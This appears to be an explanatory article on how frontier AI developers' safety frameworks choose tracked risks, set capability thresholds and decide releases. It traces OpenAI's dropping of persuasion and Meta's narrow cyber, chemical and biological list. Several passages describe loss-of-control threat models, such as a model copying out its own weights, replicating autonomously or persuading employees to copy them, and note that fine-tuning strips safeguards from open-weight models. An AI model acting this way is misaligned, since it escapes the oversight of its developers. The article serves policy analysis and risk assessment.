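# The narrowing of tracked risk categories in frontier AI developers' safety frameworks

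## Safety frameworks and the release of model weights

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer names the severe risks that its most advanced models might pose, describes the level of ability at which each risk becomes serious, and commits to safeguards once a model reaches that level. "Frontier" models are general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most capable existing ones. METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. By December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve developers with a published framework, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

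In early 2025 Meta limited its list of tracked risks to cyber, chemical and biological harm, and OpenAI dropped persuasion, its category for models that change what people believe or do. Laws and later revisions then brought back manipulation and loss of control (a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system), often with weaker consequences. These changes raise the questions of which harms count as grounds for holding a model back, who decided, and why biology and cyber stayed on the lists throughout.

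### From a named risk to a release decision

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) is a good worked example because it spells out every step. OpenAI had begun to revise it by August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), so it is unlikely to be the last version.

OpenAI's safety framework tracks a risk if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible causal path from the model to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the abilities that lead to it. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be "net new", meaning that the same people could not already cause it at the same scale and cost with existing tools and no frontier AI. It must also be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that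 people feel it at once or have no feasible way to undo it. In April 2025 OpenAI judged that three areas met these criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to do or greatly speed up AI research. It calls these tracked categories. The term also fits any risk area that another developer measures in each major model and that can delay or block a release. Many developers group biological and chemical weapons with radiological and nuclear weapons under the abbreviation CBRN.

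For each category, the company then writes a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm, what they lack today and what an AI model could supply. In biology, the main threat model concerns a person with basic technical training who wants to make a known pathogen but does not know how. Meta's framework includes a scenario in which small groups with low or moderate skill consistently carry out complex laboratory protocols.

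The capability threshold is based on the threat model and marks the point at which a model's uplift, the help it gives beyond what someone could achieve without it, becomes dangerous. OpenAI sets two thresholds. A model is High in biology if it increases an existing danger by giving that novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Critical covers unprecedented dangers. A model reaches it by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or by being able, once connected to laboratory equipment, to complete the whole production of a biological threat without human intervention. Both thresholds are defined in words, so somebody has to judge whether a model meets them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, notes that frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits used in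 aviation and nuclear power.

OpenAI tries to find the most that an adversary could get out of a model, so it tests a version that almost never refuses, with the best supporting software it has. It starts with automated tests. The biological ones cover five stages, from forming the idea through acquiring materials to releasing the agent, and include questions such as how to troubleshoot a laboratory process. If the scores are inconclusive, the company can add slower work, such as probing by human experts or studies in a real laboratory. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since users may later find better ways to draw them out.

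OpenAI requires safeguards for any model that crosses a threshold. It describes three kinds of safeguards against malicious users: training the model to refuse dangerous requests even when users try to trick it, monitoring use to catch and stop offenders, and limiting access to people OpenAI has reason to trust. It also requires security controls against theft of the model. At the High threshold, the safeguards against misuse must be in place before the model reaches outside users. At Critical, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

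The release decision comes last. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reads the test results and the evidence on safeguards and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. A board committee oversees the decision and can reverse it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared these arrangements across companies in November 2025. It found that at Anthropic the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide, and the matter then goes to the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. At Meta a leadership team decides, though the framework does not identify the team's members. Elon Musk's xAI does not explicitly define how it decides. None of these arrangements gives an outside regulator the final decision.

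Safety frameworks do sometimes trigger additional requirements. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and so needed stronger safeguards. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level.

### On the list and off it

If a model reaches the High capability level in biology, OpenAI has publicly committed to withholding it from customers until the safeguards are good enough. It has made no such commitment for risks its framework does not track, which it handles through usage policies and product teams. OpenAI's *Paris Summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) describes how its platform safety teams write usage rules, monitor models in production and act against users who break the rules. For persuasion, the company now relies on its Model Spec (the document that sets out how its models should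 behave), restrictions on political campaigning with its tools, and investigations of influence operations. Most of these measures apply after launch, and the framework does not require OpenAI to delay a release, however persuasive the model proves in testing.

Companies may still address risks that their frameworks leave out. Meta (2025) states that its framework does not reflect the full range of risks the company assesses, and OpenAI trains its models to refuse help with nuclear weapons although nuclear risk is no longer a tracked category. Managers can also postpone a launch for any reason. But when a company removes a risk from its framework, outsiders lose a published promise against which to check its conduct. Frameworks also tend to omit some well-known harms, such as unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery, according to the *International AI Safety Report*.

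OpenAI also keeps a set of research categories, which are areas under study that do not yet meet its tests for tracking. In version 2 they include nuclear and radiological weapons and several forms of autonomy, such as a model's ability to pursue long tasks, acquire resources or copy itself without human direction. For some of these, the stated response depends on a tracked category. For instance, if a model can carry out a long attack unaided, OpenAI requires extra evidence that the model itself will not misbehave, but only if the model is also High or Critical in a tracked category. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, which similarly listed capabilities that "require significant investigation" and left their thresholds and safeguards to a future version.

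Listing a risk does not have the same consequences in every framework. A framework that lists many risks but attaches weak consequences to them may constrain a developer less than one that lists few but can stop a launch. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks. The chip maker NVIDIA lists persuasion and large-scale unlawful discrimination as risks, but its framework is not one of the nine. At its highest risk score, the company requires a detailed assessment and approval by an independent committee, such as its own AI ethics committee.

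### Open-weight release

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Companies such as Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control, so users can send text and get text back but can't download the model. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and alter it. People often call these models "open source", but this is usually wrong because most developers don't release the training code and data. Meta's Llama models also come with restrictive licences.

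Nobody can recall published weights. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report* considers a significant barrier for casual misusers, but a determined person can find a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere. A developer that finds a flaw in published weights also can't fix it for every user at once, as it could if the model ran only on its own servers. It can only publish a new version and hope that people adopt it.

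Publication also removes most of the safeguards described above. Monitoring and account bans work only when requests pass through the developer's servers, which they don't when people run the model themselves. The developer also can't limit access to trusted users once anyone can download the weights. The model keeps its trained refusals, but users can remove them by fine-tuning, a short round of further training on chosen examples. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. METR says that deployment safeguards are effective only while the developer securely holds the weights. Theft would have much the same result as publication, which helps explain why eleven of the twelve frameworks include measures to protect weights.

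Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model is a more durable defence. The *International AI Safety Report* cites evidence that removing harmful material from the training data can prevent malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though it may weaken some useful abilities.

When a developer releases a model's weights, its safety framework has to rely almost entirely on capability tests. A developer that finds a dangerous ability in a hosted model can still release the model with monitoring and filters. Before releasing weights, it has to assess what the model could do for someone who has removed its refusals. OpenAI therefore treats a release of weights as a change that can require a new assessment, even of an existing model, and its testing then includes fine-tuning.

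Releasing weights also weakens usage policies, which are the fallback for risks that a safety framework does not track. The policy becomes a clause in a licence, and the developer has little means of seeing who breaks it. An untracked risk from an open-weight model is therefore subject to no published threshold before release and very little enforcement afterwards. This is the main reason the number of tracked risk categories matters more for a company that publishes weights than for one that does not.

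The case for publishing weights is still substantial. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and open weights let poorer institutions study and build on the result. Developers can adapt a model to a minority language or to medical notes, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. Much of the argument about when to publish concerns marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already make possible. The *International AI Safety Report* put the strongest open models less than a year behind the strongest closed ones as of February 2026, so a developer can often point to a comparable model that is already public. The same report warns that a series of releases can increase risk greatly even if each adds only an acceptable amount.

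### What the Seoul commitments left open

Few companies had a safety framework before the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. On 21 May the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to voluntary commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included the large American developers as well as Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu of China. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

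The companies promised to assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, during training, and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated. They also promised to explain how they would stay below those thresholds. Their strongest commitment was not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep its risk below the threshold.

The text lets each company choose which risks its framework covers and requires none in particular. Each company also sets its own thresholds, which it may define by a model's abilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people will use the model. Governments contribute "as appropriate". A company must explain how it arrived at its thresholds and publicly give its reasons for any change of approach, but it need not justify leaving a risk out to begin with. The governments were a little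 more specific about their own plans. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that 27 nations agreed at the summit to develop shared risk thresholds, and it singles out the danger of help with building biological and chemical weapons.

Compliance was uneven. Six of the original sixteen signatories are not among METR's twelve companies: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The Future of Life Institute also found no public framework from DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud, two Chinese developers that released some of the strongest open-weight models of 2025.

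The companies that did publish frameworks chose similar risk categories. Ten of the twelve frameworks name both cyber attacks and biological or CBRN weapons. Naver names biochemical weapons but not cyber attacks, and the Canadian developer Cohere names malware but not biology. Automated AI research is also a common category, while only some companies include persuasion or autonomous replication. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set out a preliminary consensus among its member developers in its *Issue Brief* on the components of a framework. The brief also recommends that frameworks cover CBRN weapons and cyber attacks, and reports no broad agreement on what else to include. The Forum based that advice partly on frameworks its members had already published, so it is weak evidence that anyone reached the same list independently.

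## 2023 to 2024: the first lists of tracked risks

OpenAI settled on its first list of tracked risks in the autumn of 2023. In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit that November, OpenAI announced a team called Preparedness, which planned to track risks including cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion, and "autonomous replication and adaptation", in which a model copies itself to new machines and keeps running without human help. Aleksander Madry, who led the team, gave the US Senate a similar list of four priorities, though he called one "individualized persuasion". On 18 December the company published a framework built around the same four risks.

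### OpenAI's beta framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered catastrophic risk, defined much as in the later version 2 but without a minimum number of victims. It tracked cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI wanted a fairly compact list, so it looked for the smallest set of "tripwires" that would have to trip before any catastrophe it could reasonably envision.

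OpenAI expected the list to grow. It described the four categories as "almost certainly not exhaustive" and assigned the Preparedness team to find new ones. Any team could propose a change to the framework, with the evidence for and against it, and the company decided on proposals the same way it decided on releases. It promised to document these decisions for its board and staff, but it didn't promise to publish them.

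Each category had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. Low meant the risk was not yet a significant problem, and Critical meant it was of the greatest concern. OpenAI admitted that the boundaries between levels were speculative.

OpenAI planned to score a model twice in each category. The pre-mitigation score came from a version without safeguards, which testers could fine-tune to bring out its most dangerous abilities. The post-mitigation score came from the same tests on a version with safeguards. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its post-mitigation scores were all Medium or below, and could develop it further only if they were all High or below.

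If a new model had scored High in cybersecurity before safeguards, OpenAI would have had to tighten its security against theft and hold the model back until refusals, filters or restricted access brought the score down to Medium. If the model had scored Critical, the company would have had to stop improving its capabilities until safeguards brought the score down to High, though it could still have worked on making the model safer.

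A model that remained High in even one category could not be deployed, whether that category was persuasion or CBRN. OpenAI defined deployment as the full range of ways to release a technology for outside use, which would include publishing a model's weights.

### The levels in each category

In cybersecurity, a Low model could help attackers only with side tasks such as translation. A Medium model made skilled attackers much more productive, for example by more than halving the time they needed for key tasks. A High model could find and exploit valuable flaws in well-defended systems by itself, or carry out an entire attack when given a detailed plan. A Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in any software, or devise and run a new kind of attack when given a general goal.

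The CBRN scale depended mainly on who the model could help. A Low model was about as useful as a textbook or search engine, and a Medium one helped experts create a known threat. The top two levels, High and Critical, were slightly broader than in version 2. A model could also reach High by helping an expert develop a new threat, and Critical by helping anyone create a known one.

OpenAI rated persuasion risk by the level of human persuasion a model could mass-produce. A Low model was about as persuasive as a poor-quality article, which OpenAI considered harmless because such articles are already everywhere. A Medium model matched typical human work, such as an opinion piece from a reputable news source or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. A High model was as effective as a "country-wide change agent", which OpenAI did not define, and could dramatically affect elections. A Critical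 model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. OpenAI thought such a model would be a powerful weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy.

On the autonomy scale, a model rated Low could take single steps on instruction. A model rated Medium could either reliably chain varied actions and acquire resources, for instance by renting a cloud server or completing a paid freelance task, or complete well-specified programming tasks in a small, self-contained codebase. A High rating required open-ended, novel machine-learning work in a codebase that a company used, at a level that would be a significant step towards the model improving itself.

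A model would reach Critical autonomy if it could survive and copy itself profitably in the outside world with little instruction, copy its own weights out despite OpenAI's existing security, or conduct AI research fully autonomously. OpenAI warned that an escaped model would be very difficult to control. It also feared that autonomous AI research could start an "intelligence explosion", in which a system gets better and better at improving itself, faster than people can react. The autonomy category therefore covered both loss of control and AI research automation.

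In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz was very happy that the framework existed but found it vague in several places. He also thought the Critical thresholds and the High threshold for autonomy were too high. If he was right, a model could become dangerous well before its score required OpenAI to act.

### Why OpenAI included persuasion

OpenAI's main argument for tracking persuasion was that AI could make it much cheaper. Strong persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of human effort, such as talking to voters one at a time or making a polished podcast. A model that was equally persuasive could do this work for almost nothing. OpenAI compared even a model rated Medium to a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce, which someone could use for biased journalism, election campaigns or scams.

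The category also included deception and social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up information or access. OpenAI published a sample scorecard, with invented ratings, to show how it might test for these abilities. Some of the proposed tests would measure whether a model could change people's political views, raise charitable donations or get people to install a browser extension. One would have a digital "friend" talk with a person over a long period.

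Other proposed tests linked persuasion to the other risks on the list. One would check whether a biology laboratory approved subtly dangerous research proposals written by a model. Others would check whether OpenAI employees gave their passwords to a phishing site, ran code with a hidden backdoor or copied the model's weights to a new location. A model that can persuade an employee to copy its weights doesn't need the hacking skills to steal them, so these tests were relevant to loss of control as well as to politics.

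OpenAI also described how it would respond if a model scored High in persuasion, and it clearly meant such a score to be able to stop a launch. The company would withhold the model and protect it against theft, probably by foreign disinformation groups. It would then add safeguards and keep testing until the score fell to Medium, and before release it would ask an outside auditor to confirm the result, if it could find a qualified one.

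OpenAI was less clear about how persuasion could cause harm large enough to meet its own definition of catastrophe. For CBRN, it described a new pathogen that could kill millions of people. For persuasion, it described damage to elections and democracy, which is serious but hard to express in deaths or dollars, and it gave no estimate of either.

### The first lists at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

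Anthropic had published the first company framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, three months before OpenAI. Google DeepMind (2024) followed in May 2024 with version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, which it aimed to put into practice by early 2025. These were the three companies' first lists:

| Developer | Date | Risk categories |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Catastrophic misuse, including biological weapons; autonomous replication |
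| OpenAI | December 2023 | Cybersecurity; CBRN; persuasion; model autonomy |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Autonomy; biosecurity; cybersecurity; machine learning R&D |

All three companies covered biological weapons and some form of autonomy, although they defined autonomy differently. Only OpenAI listed persuasion.

Google DeepMind chose its categories much as OpenAI did. It looked at the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then identified the minimal set of abilities a model would need to do so. Its preliminary research suggested that future models were most likely to pose such risks in the four areas it listed.

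Google DeepMind also named candidates for later versions of its framework, including chemical, radiological and nuclear risks, for which it was already testing its models, and AI systems that act against people. Persuasion was not among the candidates, and the company didn't explain why. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had asked a similar question but disagreed about persuasion, and neither published an argument against the other's choice. OpenAI's was the only one of the three frameworks that tracked persuasion.

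### Scores from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5

OpenAI had promised a public scorecard with a rating in each category. When it launched GPT-4o in May 2024, however, it reported only that the model did not score above Medium in any category. In late July it added an overall rating of Medium, both before and after safeguards. *OpenAI Preparedness scorecard*, a post written soon afterwards, argued that this still fell short of the promise. OpenAI published the scores for each category on 8 August, almost three months after the launch, in its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), a report on the model's abilities, risks and safety tests.

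The system cards for GPT-4o and three later releases give these ratings:

| Model | Date of system card | Cybersecurity | CBRN | Persuasion | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Deep research | February 2025 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |

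Persuasion was the first category to reach Medium in OpenAI's published scores, and it was the only reason GPT-4o's overall rating was Medium. CBRN had also reached Medium by January 2025, when o3-mini became the first model to reach that level for autonomy. Deep research, a tool that carries out long investigations on the web, was the first to reach Medium for cybersecurity.

GPT-4o only just reached Medium for persuasion. OpenAI compared GPT-4o's articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers, and measured how far each changed people's opinions on political topics such as abortion, immigration and the minimum wage. The AI material was no more persuasive overall, but it did better in three of twelve comparisons. Under the thresholds OpenAI had fixed in advance, this put the model's text slightly above Low. Three results out of twelve could easily be chance, so this is weak evidence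 that GPT-4o was as persuasive as a professional writer.

OpenAI rated the persuasion risk of GPT-4o's voice as Low. To test it, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states without a competitive Senate race and measured changes in their hypothetical party preferences. Recorded clips of the AI voice had an effect of 6.08%, compared with 7.82% for human recordings. Live conversations with the model had an effect of 5.74%, compared with 8.85% for conversations with a person. A week later, the effect of the AI conversations had shrunk to 0.82%, and the effect of the AI clips had disappeared. The effects of the human versions had also shrunk, to 1.78% for conversations and 1.19% for recordings.

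In the system card for o3-mini, OpenAI (2025) judged that the model's arguments were about as persuasive as human writing on the same topics, but no better than those of top human writers. One of its tests used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. OpenAI compared the models' replies with human ones and placed GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini within the "top 80–90th percentile of humans", according to Kowatek's *OpenAI used this subreddit to test AI persuasion*.

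Older models had done much worse on this test of short written arguments. Ars Technica reported that ChatGPT-3.5, from 2022, ranked in the 38th percentile, while o1-mini reached the 77th in September 2024. The test measured replies to people who had asked for counterarguments, and such people may be easier to persuade than most.

OpenAI (2025) tested GPT-4.5 in two games between AI models. In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and tries to get money from another, which has just received an imaginary $100. GPT-4.5 obtained a payment in 57% of conversations with GPT-4o, more than any other model tested. It often succeeded by asking for only two or three dollars, so it collected less in total than deep research, which obtained 21% of the available money.

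In MakeMeSay, a model tries to get its partner to say a secret codeword without realising what the word is. GPT-4.5 succeeded 72% of the time against GPT-4o. Deep research succeeded 24% of the time, less often than GPT-4o did in the same role.

### What a Medium rating changed

The persuasion scores in these system cards could not have blocked a release, because the framework allowed OpenAI to deploy models rated Medium. A critical post titled *GPT-4o system card* argued that the Medium thresholds "don't matter at all" and that the High ones were alarmingly high. The claim about Medium was correct as a description of OpenAI's release rule.

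The rating had some effect on safeguards. In the o3-mini system card, OpenAI linked stronger safeguards to the Medium ratings for persuasion, CBRN and autonomy. It had trained its reasoning models, including o3-mini, to refuse some political persuasion tasks, increased its monitoring for misuse, and investigated suspected influence operations (covert campaigns to shape public opinion). OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) lists similar measures. The company might have taken some of these steps anyway, since its usage policies already restricted political uses of its models.

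These safeguards did not lower the persuasion ratings of o3-mini or GPT-4.5, which both remained at Medium after mitigation. OpenAI's sample scorecard from 2023 had shown safeguards reducing persuasion from Medium to Low. For o3-mini, OpenAI's advisory group kept the ratings the same after mitigation in every category as a precaution. For GPT-4.5 in MakeMeSay, OpenAI didn't plot a separate score without safeguards because the model does not refuse the task. A request to steer a conversation towards a particular word looks harmless, so training a model to refuse dangerous requests may do little to limit this kind of skill.

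This would have mattered if a model had reached High, because OpenAI would then have had to show that its safeguards lowered the persuasion risk by a full level before releasing the model. None of the four system cards shows such a reduction. For CBRN, however, refusals had a measurable effect. On detailed questions about creating biological threats, GPT-4.5's highest score on any stage was 59% before safeguards, and it scored 0% on every stage afterwards.

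There is no confirmed case of a persuasion rating delaying or restricting one of these releases. In February 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was offering deep research only in ChatGPT, and not through its API, which lets outside developers build on its models, while it reconsidered its approach to persuasion. All Global News' *Why OpenAI Isn't Releasing Deep Research via API* quotes the statement. OpenAI then told reporters that the wording was wrong and that the two matters were separate, according to an update to TechCrunch's *Why OpenAI isn't bringing deep research to its API just yet*. It also revised the document.

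### Early doubts about measuring persuasion

OpenAI's persuasion scale was easiest to test at its lower levels. Researchers can tell Low from Medium by showing people an AI-written article and a human-written one and comparing the effects. For High, the lowest level at which a score could block a release, OpenAI needed to compare a model with someone who changes the politics of a whole country, which is hard to do in an experiment.

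In the o3-mini system card, OpenAI noted that weeks or months of contact with a model might affect people in ways that its persuasion studies did not capture. By the time it released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, OpenAI was "reconsidering" how to assess persuasion. It explained that the danger depends not only on persuasive writing but also on how someone personalises the material, distributes it at scale and presents it to people over time. The influence operations it had detected often depended on repeated exposure or emotional reliance.

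By that standard, MakeMePay and MakeMeSay were poor measures of the danger. Both measured success against GPT-4o in a single conversation, and an AI model playing a role may be much easier or harder to fool than a person with real money at stake. The two games also ranked the models differently, since deep research extracted the most money in MakeMePay but did badly in MakeMeSay. Both models were rated Medium, so outsiders could learn little from the rating about which was more dangerous.

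Other categories had measurement problems too. OpenAI tested cybersecurity with hacking puzzles, in which a model searches for hidden text in a deliberately vulnerable system. In the deep research system card, OpenAI acknowledged that these puzzles do not represent real cyber operations, which require an attacker to chain many steps and avoid detection. Its tests for nuclear risk used no classified information, and it acknowledged that this limited what it could conclude.

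OpenAI's plans for cybersecurity and biology were more concrete than those for persuasion. For cybersecurity, it intended to build a realistic simulated network where models would have to carry out complete attacks. For biology, it was developing harder tests because its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known threats, which would put them at High. It announced no comparable test for persuasion, and none of its models appeared close to High in that category.

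In its update for the February 2025 Paris summit, OpenAI still listed persuasion as a tracked category and promised a revised framework later that year. The revision, version 2, came in April and removed persuasion from the list. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the first under version 2, gives ratings only for that version's three tracked categories.

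## February 2025: Meta limits its framework to cyber, chemical and biological harm

On 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit, Meta published its first safety framework. It covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, but had no category for persuasion, autonomy, AI research automation, or nuclear and radiological weapons. The framework was narrow only compared with those of other companies, since Meta had no earlier list to cut. METR compared the existing policies in August 2024 and found thresholds for autonomous replication and automated AI research as well as for biological weapons and cyberattacks.

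In version 1.1, Meta called the framework a "first iteration" and expected to update it as the technology and its own understanding of the risks developed.

Near the start of its framework, Meta wrote that the document "does not, therefore, reflect the full spectrum of risks that we assess for". Later it said it wanted to concentrate on the most urgent outcomes instead of theoretical risks that "may not plausibly be presented by the technology we are actually building". Meta did not name the omitted risks in either passage, so readers have to infer from its tests for inclusion why it omitted them.

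### A publisher of open weights sets limits on release

Meta had released its Llama models with open weights since February 2023, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally kept their most advanced models closed (Fortune, 2026). By early 2025 Meta was the leading American publisher of open-weight models. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had said he intended to make even artificial general intelligence openly available. TechRadar's *Meta reveals what kinds of AI even it would think too risky* contrasted that ambition with the new framework, in which Meta described models it would not release.

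In *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), the announcement accompanying the framework, Meta wrote that "open sourcing AI is not optional" and called it essential to America's lead in technology. It also argued that openness makes models safer because outsiders can test them and report what they find. In the framework, Meta said it intended to keep releasing models openly and promised to weigh benefits as well as risks for any model below the highest risk level.

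The Center for AI Policy, a US group that advocated binding safety evaluations, called Meta's acceptance that some models may be too dangerous to release a "refreshing concession". It noted that the concession was not entirely voluntary, since Meta had promised at Seoul to publish thresholds for intolerable risk.

Meta soon became more cautious about openness. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025). By April 2026 Meta planned to keep some of its largest new models proprietary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

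### Six outcomes and the scenarios behind them

Meta built its framework around outcomes, which are the disasters it wants to prevent. Its reasoning was that model abilities change quickly, while the disasters worth preventing stay much the same. For each outcome it wrote at least one threat scenario, a description of how someone could use a model to bring the outcome about. It labelled the outcomes Cyber 1 to 3 and CB 1 to 3:

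| Label | Outcome | Threat scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber 1 | Automated takeover of a corporate network that follows best security practice | A model runs a whole attack, such as holding data to ransom or stealing vital trade secrets, much more cheaply than black-market services or in a short time |
| Cyber 2 | Automated discovery and reliable use of critical unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can fix them | A model finds and exploits flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more, again cheaply or quickly |
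| Cyber 3 | Widespread economic damage from fraud and scams | A model runs a scam from start to finish, from winning the victim's trust to moving the money, much more cheaply than black-market services |
| CB 1 | The spread of known medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skill | Small groups gain the knowledge to complete complex chemical and biological work, or can consistently carry out difficult laboratory protocols |
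| CB 2 | The spread of high-impact biological weapons, comparable to known agents, to highly skilled people | A well-resourced group obtains such an agent and scales up production, or makes a medium-impact agent as dangerous as a high-impact one |
| CB 3 | The development of high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities by highly skilled people | A group with extensive resources develops a new agent meaningfully faster |

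Each of Meta's threat scenarios covers only part of the path to a disaster, but it is a part that Meta considered essential. If a model cannot enable an attacker to complete that part, Meta concludes that the attacker still cannot cause the disaster. If the model can, the attacker may still lack something else, such as materials or laboratory space, so Meta investigates further.

Meta then lists "enabling capabilities", the abilities a model would need to carry out the scenario. For Cyber 2, the model must reliably find and exploit security flaws in large, real codebases. For Cyber 3, it must plan over a long period, use websites and other tools, and finish multi-step tasks by itself. For most of the biological scenarios, it needs knowledge equivalent to a PhD in the relevant speciality.

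Meta first runs an "absence validation test" on an early version of the model, aiming to show that it lacks the abilities the scenarios require. If the model is too weak at finding software flaws, for example, training continues and Meta keeps monitoring that ability. If the model is good enough, Meta tests whether it could carry out the Cyber 2 scenario. Meta may also run an uplift study, in which one group attempts a task with the model and a control group works without it.

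Meta chose this approach partly to avoid treating a model as dangerous because of a single ability. For example, skill at finding software flaws is useful to both attackers and a company's security team. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), thresholds based on threat scenarios connect a model's abilities directly to real harm, but comprehensive and realistic scenarios are hard to define and evaluate.

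Outsiders can check only part of Meta's work because the company withheld the detailed steps within each scenario, partly for security reasons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* still gave Meta the highest score of twelve companies for modelling how risks lead to harm, though that score was only 41%.

### The four tests for inclusion

Meta included an outcome only if it was plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI adopted very similar criteria in April 2025, with measurability as a separate requirement.

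Meta considers an outcome plausible if the company can identify a causal path to it and define at least one threat scenario that testers can simulate. The simulation requirement excludes far-fetched ideas, but it can also exclude reasonable concerns. For example, someone might have good reasons to fear that AI systems will gradually gain influence over companies and governments, which seems hard for a developer to simulate before a release.

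Meta's framework defines a catastrophic outcome as one with large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects. This excludes harassment, individual crimes and most cases of discrimination, however serious they are for the victims. Meta gave no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. xAI's framework, by comparison, sets its threshold for misuse at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

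The net new test excludes outcomes that the same people can already achieve at the same scale and cost "with existing tools and resources". Fraud in general is not net new, because criminals already run scams. Cyber 3 can still pass the test because a model that ran the whole scam would make it much cheaper. OpenAI argued similarly for tracking persuasion in 2023, saying that AI could make it much cheaper. The net new test therefore doesn't clearly exclude persuasion.

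The "instantaneous or irremediable" test excludes slow harms that a society could notice and correct, such as a gradual loss of trust in the news. This is most likely why Meta left out persuasion, since a campaign to change public opinion takes time and opponents can respond to it. But Meta did not give this reason, and an election won through manipulation might be very hard to reverse.

Cyber 3 does not fit this test very well either. Meta's example is "pig butchering", a scam in which the criminal builds a relationship with the victim before taking their money. The damage accumulates slowly across many victims, and banks or governments can sometimes compensate them. Meta didn't explain how this outcome passed the test. The outcome also depends on a model's ability to win people's trust, so Meta's framework covers some of what OpenAI called persuasion when it ends in fraud.

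Meta's omission of nuclear weapons is also hard to explain. A nuclear explosion would be catastrophic and immediate, so if the four tests excluded it, Meta must have thought that AI help was implausible or would add nothing new. It published neither argument. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Meta 10% for explaining its exclusions, and noted that OpenAI tracked AI research automation under very similar criteria. Since the two companies still reached different lists, the criteria left a lot to each company's judgement.

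### When Meta would withhold a model or stop developing it

Meta sorts models into three levels of risk: moderate, high and critical.

A moderate-risk model gives no significant uplift towards any threat scenario, and Meta can release it. The security measures and other safeguards depend on how Meta plans to release the model.

A model is high risk if it gives significant uplift, meaning that it makes people much better at key tasks, but does not enable anyone to carry out a whole threat scenario. Meta would not release such a model. Only a core research team could use it, so Meta could neither offer it as a hosted service nor publish its weights. Meta would also add safeguards until the risk fell to moderate.

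Meta classifies a model as critical if it would "uniquely enable" at least one threat scenario and Meta cannot reduce that risk sufficiently for the planned deployment. Meta would then stop development and allow only a small number of experts to use the model. It also promises to protect the model against theft, but only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable".

Meta could resume development after stopping it. It would first try to reduce the risk and look for other barriers between the scenario and the disaster. If it found one, it would add a new threat scenario to the framework and test the model again. The model could then move down to high risk, even though its abilities had not changed. If Meta found no other barrier, it would keep development on hold until it had adequate safeguards.

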